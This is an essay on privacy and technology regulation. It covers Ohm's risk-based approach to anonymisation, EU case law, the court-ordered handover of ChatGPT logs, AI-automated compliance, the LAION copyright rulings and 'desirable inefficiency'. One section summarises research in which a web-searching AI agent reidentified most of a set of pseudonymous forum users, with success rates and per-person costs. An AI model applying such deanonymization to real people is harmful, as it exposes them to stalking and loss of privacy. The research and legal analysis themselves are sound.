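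The remaining option was to wait for better technology. A data holder can keep the records and answer researchers' questions about them, adding random noise to each answer. Differential privacy, Dwork's preferred standard, adds enough noise that no answer reveals much about any one person. Ohm thought these methods were safer but slow, expensive and sometimes too inaccurate. For example, a city planning a bus route for elderly residents might get the wrong answer because of the noise.

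### The five factors

Instead of asking whether a dataset is anonymous, Ohm wanted regulators to estimate the risk in each setting from five factors:

1. **Handling technique.** How difficult has the data holder made reidentification? Ohm expected experts to be able to grade techniques as high, medium or low risk, but not to give exact percentages.
2. **Public or private release.** Can anyone download the data, or only a known recipient?
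3. **Quantity.** How much does the dataset contain, and how long will the holder keep it?
4. **Motive.** Who would gain from identifying people? Academic researchers rarely would, but identity thieves might.
5. **Trust.** What reason is there to rely on the recipient, and can anyone check?

Regulators would then weigh the risk and the sensitivity of the data against the benefits of sharing. For medical research, Ohm would let verified researchers exchange complete records, including the birth dates and full ZIP codes that are on HIPAA's list of details to remove, with audits and penalties for abuse. He would restrict the sharing of search queries more tightly, because they can reveal as much as hospital records and the benefits of sharing them are smaller. He thought regulators should often ban public releases.

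That last recommendation is the most vulnerable to Jane Yakowitz's defence of open data in *Tragedy of the Data Commons* (2011). Brasher's *Addressing the Failure of Anonymization* (2018) cites her for the argument that restricting data prevents useful work. Ohm had conceded that in medicine people could die as a result, and his plan for trusted researchers is meant to reduce that harm. But the plan mostly helps people with credentials. An outsider who wants to check a published study would find it harder to get the data than under open release.

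Rubinstein and Hartzog would have the law focus on the precautions around a dataset rather than the dataset itself. Their model is data security law, which requires a company to take reasonable steps to reduce risk even if no harm has occurred. They build on the FTC's 2012 advice that a company should deidentify data reasonably, promise publicly not to reidentify it, and prohibit recipients by contract from doing so. Their risk factors overlap heavily with Ohm's, and they share his dislike of the word "anonymous".

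A duty to follow a process is easier to audit than a prediction about unknown adversaries. The difficulty is deciding who defines "reasonable". Rubinstein and Hartzog would rely on industry standards, but Ohm (2025) warns in *Focusing Privacy Law* that when agencies defer to companies' own reading of broad privacy rules, the result is often no governance. A regulator could reduce this problem by specifying some precautions itself, such as access logs and a ban on reidentification by recipients.

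### Reidentification by language models

Language models can now identify people from anonymised text, much as the reporters identified Thelma Arnold. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) began with 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each person's posts, removed names, usernames and other direct identifiers, and gave the result to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 people (67 percent), and 90 percent of the names it proposed were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

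The researchers also tried the agent on partly redacted interviews, published by Anthropic, in which 125 scientists discussed how they used AI. Among 33 who described their past research, it appears to have identified nine correctly and two wrongly. The researchers had to check these matches by hand and could not be certain of them. An earlier attack by Li on the same interviews identified six of 24 scientists.

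Lermen and colleagues compared language models with an adapted version of the Netflix method by trying to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. When 99 percent of guesses had to be correct, the adapted Netflix method found 0.1 percent of the matches and the language models found 45.1 percent. A test on Reddit film discussions supports Ohm's quantity factor. With 90 percent of guesses correct, the models matched 3.1 percent of people who had mentioned one film in both sets of posts, but 48.1 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

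The success rate would probably be lower for people who try harder to hide than those who link their forum account to LinkedIn. The experiments also did not test the kind of medical tables El Emam defends. But they weaken the case for releasing free text, because clues can appear in any sentence and there is no fixed list of fields to delete.

European law now gives particular weight to whether the recipient of data can identify the people in it. *EDPS v SRB*, decided by the EU's Court of Justice on September 4, 2025, concerned comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a failed Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that handles failing banks, had replaced the names with codes, kept the key and sent the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The court held that coded data are not automatically personal data for every recipient, because some may have no reasonable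 means of identifying the people. But the Board could identify the people who commented, and it had to judge its duty to tell them about Deloitte from its own position when it collected the comments.

Ohm feared in 2010 that reidentification would stretch European law to cover almost all data, and the ruling limits that expansion. It also complicates the scheme that Brasher urged the United States to copy. Under that scheme, coded data stay within the law but carry lighter duties, which remains true for whoever holds the key but not necessarily for the recipient. But if an agent costing a few dollars can identify who wrote a comment, a recipient may have the "reasonable means" to identify people after all.

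### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

The copyright suits against OpenAI raised a similar problem. On November 7, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to give the plaintiffs 20 million ChatGPT conversations after deidentifying them. She relied on the deidentification and on an existing protective order, which limits who may see the evidence and how they may use it. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on January 5, 2026.

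The release looks risky when judged by handling technique. Software can delete names and email addresses, but a user who mentions a rare illness, a job and a small town may still be identifiable. The release looks much safer when judged by whether it is public or private, since only people covered by the protective order will receive this file, while anyone could download AOL's.

The size of the sample is a concern. It contains 20 million conversations, as many as the search queries AOL released, and a conversation can reveal far more than a query. OpenAI had proposed searching the sample and handing over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works, which would have exposed fewer people. The court accepted that the other conversations could matter too, because they bear on OpenAI's fair use defence.

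The plaintiffs' lawyers want evidence of copying and have little motive to identify users. Their clients include the *New York Times*, whose reporters identified Thelma Arnold, so it matters that the logs stay out of the newsroom. Someone who stole the logs would have a stronger motive to identify users. Running an agent on every conversation, at $1 to $4 each, would cost $20 million to $80 million, but running it on the 1,000 most promising would cost $1,000 to $4,000. The agent might succeed less often than it did on Hacker News, where it worked from a person's whole posting history.

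Trust is the strongest factor in favour of the handover, because a judge can punish a lawyer who breaks the order. Posting the files online would fail Ohm's test, but on balance the handover passes if the conversations stay on secure machines that log every search, and the recipients are forbidden to reidentify anyone and must delete the files when the case ends.

A protective order covers only one lawsuit. Ohm now wants legislatures to write narrow laws for particular kinds of sensitive data or particular uses, on top of any general privacy law. He suggests, for example, a law on "intellectual privacy" to protect online searches, reading habits and private communications. Such a law would easily cover ChatGPT conversations. In 2010 he favoured extra rules for specific sectors, but he now says legislatures should be reluctant to write more of them, because HIPAA covers hospitals but not most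 health apps.

He has also become more cautious about treating data as sensitive because of what it could reveal. The privacy scholar Daniel Solove argues that laws on sensitive data make little sense when software can infer sensitive facts from ordinary ones. Ohm replies that a merely theoretical inference should not make data sensitive, and that regulators could publish lists of the inferences that have become practical. This is easier to administer than his 2010 position, in which he compared updating lists of identifying fields to whack-a-mole. It also exempts more of the harmless-looking facts that worried him then from the special rules. Film ratings, for example, would be exempt until a regulator accepted that they can reveal someone's politics or religion.

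## Weighing a rule's compliance costs and the delay it builds in

Companies that oppose new privacy or AI rules usually argue that compliance would cost too much. In *Toward Compliance Zero* (2025), Ohm argued that lawmakers will soon be able to ignore part of that objection. He predicted that AI will make compliance so cheap that "we should consider most regulations to impose no compliance burden whatsoever". He expected new consultancies to sell automated compliance at low prices, so small firms would benefit as well as companies with large legal departments.

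Ohm defines compliance burden as the work of understanding a rule and documenting obedience to it. This includes paperwork and harder tasks that have so far needed a person's judgment. It excludes the changes in behavior the rule requires. If a city bans facial recognition, the police must dismantle their system and find other ways to investigate, but Ohm counts neither as compliance burden. The narrow definition makes his thesis easier to defend, but it also means the thesis doesn't address the concerns of a company that mainly fears having to change its product.

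The compliance burden he does count varies widely from firm to firm. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, cite an estimate that the average US firm spends 1.34 percent of its labour costs on tasks related to regulation, so free compliance would save such a firm very little. They also cite HSBC, which put its spending on financial crime compliance at $750 million to $800 million a year, about a quarter of the operating budget of its US business.

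### Ohm's evidence

Ohm first argues that compliance is mostly a simpler kind of legal work. Several US law schools offer compliance degrees that take one year instead of three, often online, for students who will never take the bar exam. In randomised experiments, law students who used AI tools worked faster and did better work on most tasks. Ohm reasons that if AI can help with difficult legal work, it should be able to handle the easier kind. He also cites reports that Meta would begin to automate up to 90 percent of its risk assessments.

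But a student who works faster with AI still costs money. The short degrees are also weak evidence of how compliance staff spend their time. They may spend much of it asking engineers what the company built, and AI cannot summarise decisions that were never written down.

In his second argument, Ohm goes through the duties in the EU's AI Act, which critics have called cripplingly burdensome. The Act is as long as a novel, and Ohm thought teams of lawyers would need weeks to work out how its requirements fit together. A language model can produce a passable summary in seconds. If a company's AI system falls into the Act's high-risk category, the company must document the system's purpose and design, assess its data for bias, and write clear instructions for customers. Most of this work is reading, summarising and writing. Ohm also suggests using video generators to make training films for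 staff.

Ohm called this a back-of-the-envelope analysis, and it strays from his own definition of compliance costs. He counts the Act's requirement that companies prevent and respond to attacks on their systems as compliance work that AI can partly do. But securing a system changes how a company builds it, and his definition excludes the cost of such changes. AI may well make those changes cheaper too, but that is a much bigger prediction.

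It is also too early to compare the prediction with what companies spend on the high-risk duties. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed those duties to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

### The photographer who lost in Hamburg

Ohm's third piece of evidence is a German court case. Robert Kneschke, a stock photographer, sued LAION, a nonprofit that had downloaded one of his photographs while building a dataset of web addresses for images, which it publishes for free. The dataset contains 5.85 billion pairs of images and text, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026), and developers have used it to find training pictures for image generators such as Stable Diffusion.

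German copyright law allows people to copy works for text and data mining, which means analysing large collections by computer. The owner of an online work can opt out, but only in machine-readable form. Many websites use a file called robots.txt to tell automated programs which pages they may visit. The agency that displayed Kneschke's photograph had instead written its ban in ordinary prose on its website.

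According to Ohm, the Hamburg trial court agreed that such terms were machine-readable, because "state-of-the-art technologies" now include language models that can find and interpret them. The judges also thought it inconsistent to let developers build these models under the mining exception without requiring them to use the models to respect opt-outs. Ohm thought this showed the law beginning to recognise that AI can do compliance work.

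The court's remarks on website terms did not decide the case. The court dismissed the action in September 2024, according to the English translation in Pesch's *The case of LAION* (2025). It relied on a separate exception for scientific research, which has no opt-out. Law360 reported that the remarks concerned what might have happened if LAION had copied the photograph for a commercial purpose.

The appeal court then disagreed with the lower court about the opt-out. On December 10, 2025, three months after Ohm's essay appeared, it ruled for LAION under the general mining exception as well as the research one. Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted* explains that the judges found an opt-out written in ordinary prose insufficient in 2021, when the copying took place. ECIJA's *Germany* (2026) adds that the owner has to prove that machines could read the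 opt-out at the time of the copying. Because language models have improved so much since 2021, a photographer suing over copying in 2026 might succeed where Kneschke failed.

Courts elsewhere have also disagreed over what counts as a valid opt-out. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* reports that an Amsterdam court required opt-outs that automated systems could detect and process in a 2024 ruling, while a Danish court accepted a ban in a public web policy in October 2025. Germany's Federal Court of Justice scheduled a hearing in Kneschke's case for September 3, 2026, according to CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026). Zeitgeistish reports that the court will rule on December 17.

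Even a ruling for Kneschke would not show that compliance costs almost nothing. If a model could check the terms for one image for a hundredth of a cent, checking 5.85 billion images separately would cost $585,000. A scraper could save most of that by reading each website's terms only once, but misreading the terms for 1 percent of the images would still mean 58.5 million errors.

### What remains after automation

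Ohm argues that if language models are too unreliable for this work, as some readers may think, then AI makes enough mistakes to need strict regulation, and the case for regulating AI companies still holds. That argument doesn't support his claim about tax, climate and consumer law, because companies in those fields would still have to pay people to do the work.

Ohm also lists costs that will remain even if AI works well. Companies will have to pay to set up and run AI agents, which also use energy. A rule may require a board to review a decision or a company to consult the public, and AI cannot fully replace those meetings. It also cannot settle what an ambiguous rule means. These caveats are hard to reconcile with his statement that, when someone asks whether a proposal imposes an undue compliance burden, "the answer will always be 'no.'"

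In a hypothetical case, a rule takes a company 1,000 hours a year, including 200 hours of deliberation that it requires from directors and outside reviewers. If AI takes over the other 800 hours of reading, record-keeping and drafting, the company still spends those 200 hours, plus the time employees need to check the AI's work.

| Checking time, as a share of the 800 hours | Hours of checking | Hours of deliberation | Total hours left |
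|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 10 percent | 80 | 200 | 280 |
| 25 percent | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| 50 percent | 400 | 200 | 600 |

If checking takes 10 percent of the original time, the company's work falls from 25 forty-hour weeks to seven. At $100 an hour, the cost falls from $100,000 to $28,000, plus the price of running the AI. The saving could decide whether a small firm enters a market, but the remaining cost isn't close to zero. If the rule also forces the company to spend $400,000 redesigning a product, its total cost falls only from $500,000 to $428,000, or about 14 percent.

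Lawmakers could easily add enough rules to use up the time AI saves. Four such rules would take 1,120 hours with AI, more than one rule took without it. Ohm also worries that if software can follow any law, legislators may write laws that no person can understand, and companies may find new ways to exploit the complexity.

### Waiting until compliance is cheap

O'Keefe and Frazier say they are on opposite sides of the debate about how strictly to regulate AI. They agree with Ohm that AI will make much compliance work cheaper, but they expect larger costs to remain than he does. An AI agent cannot physically guard a data centre, and some safety tests need people to attack a model by hand. If a law makes developers wait six months before distributing a model's weights, software cannot shorten the wait. They disagree with Ohm partly because they count the cost of redesigning a product as a compliance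 cost and he does not.

O'Keefe and Frazier also think Ohm largely overlooks timing. A legislature that expects compliance costs to fall still has to decide what to do in the meantime. They propose an "automatability trigger", a clause that keeps a law from taking effect until AI can do the compliance work cheaply.

Their example is a bill to fine anyone who exports certain models' weights without authorisation. It would cover a model that cost more than $10 million to train and that raises an untrained person's chance of engineering a pathogen by 50 percent, or halves the cost of doing so. Testing for this now relies heavily on human experts, whom a small developer might struggle to afford. The law would therefore take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce finds an automated test that costs no more than $10,000 per model. The test would have to wrongly flag no more than 1 percent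 of harmless models and miss no more than 1 percent of dangerous ones. These numbers are placeholders for legislators to change.

O'Keefe and Frazier concede that a dangerous model could arrive before the test is ready, leaving the public unprotected. They expect a trigger to encourage the development of compliance tools, because regulated companies will want to buy them. But it could also give some developers a reason to delay the test, since a developer that wants to export its model freely benefits for as long as no adequate test exists. A trigger is therefore a poor fit for weapons risks and a better fit for routine transparency reports, where a late start would do less damage. The EU's postponement is a cruder approach to timing because it sets fixed dates that apply whether or not the tools are ready.

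### Delay that protects something

Ohm had argued years earlier that some delays are worth having, even if a six-month wait looks like pure waste to a legislator who considers only the cost of compliance. In *Desirable Inefficiency* (2018), Ohm and Frankle used the title term for delay or effort that designers deliberately build into a digital system to protect a value such as fairness or security. Such a system does a basic job less efficiently than it could because it is also solving a second problem that involves human judgment or values. For instance, a mail server either delivers a message or fails to, but people disagree about which messages are spam.

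Their main example is IEX, a stock exchange that sends all its trading messages through 38 miles of fibre-optic cable coiled in a box, which delays them by 350 microseconds (millionths of a second). The delay protects fairness by preventing front-running. A broker buying a large block of shares usually splits the order among several exchanges. A high-frequency trader who sees one piece of the order can race to the other exchanges, buy first, and profit when the rest of the order raises the price. Because news of a trade on IEX also has to pass through the cable, the trader learns about it too late to buy first. The delay also slows trading for everyone else who uses the exchange. High-frequency traders reply that IEX is the unfair party, because it takes away an advantage they paid for.

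Bitcoin uses computing power and electricity to protect the integrity of its records. Thousands of computers keep their own copies of the ledger, and the copies can differ because messages arrive late or get lost. A cheat could exploit these differences to spend the same money twice. To prevent this, a computer must solve a mathematical puzzle, which has no other use, before it can add a batch of transactions. The network adjusts the difficulty so that one computer succeeds about every ten minutes, which gives the others time to receive the update. The puzzle also stops anyone from outvoting the network with many fake computers, because they cannot do the calculations.

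A phone protects its owner's data by imposing longer and longer waits after wrong passcodes. These waits take little of the owner's time but add up for a thief, who has to guess over and over. A four-digit passcode has 10,000 combinations. A machine could try them all in under three hours at one guess a second, but would need more than a year at one guess an hour. In the San Bernardino shooting case, the FBI demanded that Apple let it guess the shooter's passcode at any speed.

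Economists objected that these systems are not inefficient, because each efficiently solves a harder problem. Ohm and Frankle answered that they were using "inefficient" as computer scientists do. Their policy argument does not depend on the label. They wanted regulators to copy the technique, for example by imposing a one-hour delay on facial recognition services. The delay would stop a predator at a playground from identifying a child quickly enough to gain the child's trust.

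They called this putting the "server on Mars". A regulator could adjust the delay by moving the imaginary server to the Moon (1.3 seconds) or Neptune (eight hours). The delay works only against someone who needs an answer immediately, and a stalker who photographs a stranger can wait a few hours for a name.

### How size changes the harm

A small burden on each action can also restrain large operators while barely affecting ordinary people. In the early 1990s, Cynthia Dwork, whose work on privacy Ohm later used, and Moni Naor proposed requiring a computer to solve a puzzle before sending an email. If each puzzle took ten seconds, someone who sent 30 emails a day would use five minutes of computer time. A spammer sending 1,000 a minute would need about 167 computers running continuously. However, a spammer with a botnet could make other people's computers solve the puzzles.

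In *Regulating at Scale* (2018), Ohm argued that the law usually fails to account properly for a company's size. Many penalties multiply a fixed sum by the number of victims, such as $10,000 for each person wiretapped or about $40,000 for each child monitored without parental consent, so a company that harms twice as many people pays twice as much. Ohm thought the power and harm of some online companies grow much faster than the number of victims.

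For example, the number of pairs of users who could contact each other grows faster than the number of users. A platform with 1,000 users has 499,500 possible pairs, and a platform with 10,000 has about 50 million. If harm were proportional to the number of pairs, it would grow about a hundredfold while a penalty per user grew tenfold. But many harms do not grow this way, so a legislator would need evidence about the particular harm before raising penalties this steeply.

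Higher penalties may also be the wrong remedy. McKenna and Hartzog (2026), in *Taking Scale Seriously in Technology Law*, argue that scale can create new kinds of harm as well as more of the old kind. One person who recognises a neighbour in the street does little harm, but a network of cameras that recognises everyone can make it impossible to attend a protest anonymously. A delay or a ban might address that harm better than a larger fine.

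### Whether cheap compliance removes useful delay

For generative AI, Ohm has put less emphasis on delaying a model's release. In *Regulating Generative AI*, a set of slides from February 2024, he doubted that requiring a licence before release would strike the right balance. Nobody can be certain which risks remain in a model. He preferred a continuous version of the fix-and-retest cycle he recommends for fine-tuning. Regulators could recall a faulty model, as the Consumer Product Safety Commission does with dangerous products. He wanted government auditors and academic researchers to look for problems too, because companies' incentives would never be enough.

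Low compliance costs would help with this, because automated tests could run after every fix. But a recall would not affect weights that have already been published, and open release is a problem, according to the slides.

The slides also list *Desirable Inefficiency* with two of Ohm's later articles on designing friction into technology. He wrote *Governance Seams* with Brett Frischmann, and *Fact or Friction* with Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero and Ashwin Ramaswami. *Fact or Friction* applies the idea to false news, and its subtitle includes the phrase "Mandating Friction". For example, a platform might make users wait before sharing a story, which would slow them down but give them a chance to reconsider.

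In *Toward Compliance Zero*, Ohm still asks for "frictionful regulation", but he does not say which friction to keep. Automation would not shorten a fixed delay like IEX's, but it could easily remove delay that comes from effort. Suppose an engineer spends two days writing a required risk assessment for a new feature and realises on the second day that the feature reveals users' locations. If a model writes the assessment in a minute, the company still has its document and saves two days that Ohm's definition counts as compliance burden, but nobody has spent those days thinking about the feature.

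But the engineer might have copied last year's assessment, and the model might have spotted the problem. Most paperwork is not desirable inefficiency, because nobody designed its slowness to protect anything. If legislators want people to stop and think, they should require that directly. A rule could make a named engineer responsible for approving the feature and require a week's wait between the assessment and the launch, while letting AI handle the remaining paperwork. Because the paperwork would then cost very little, a company that opposed the rule would have to explain its objection to the wait or to the engineer's approval.
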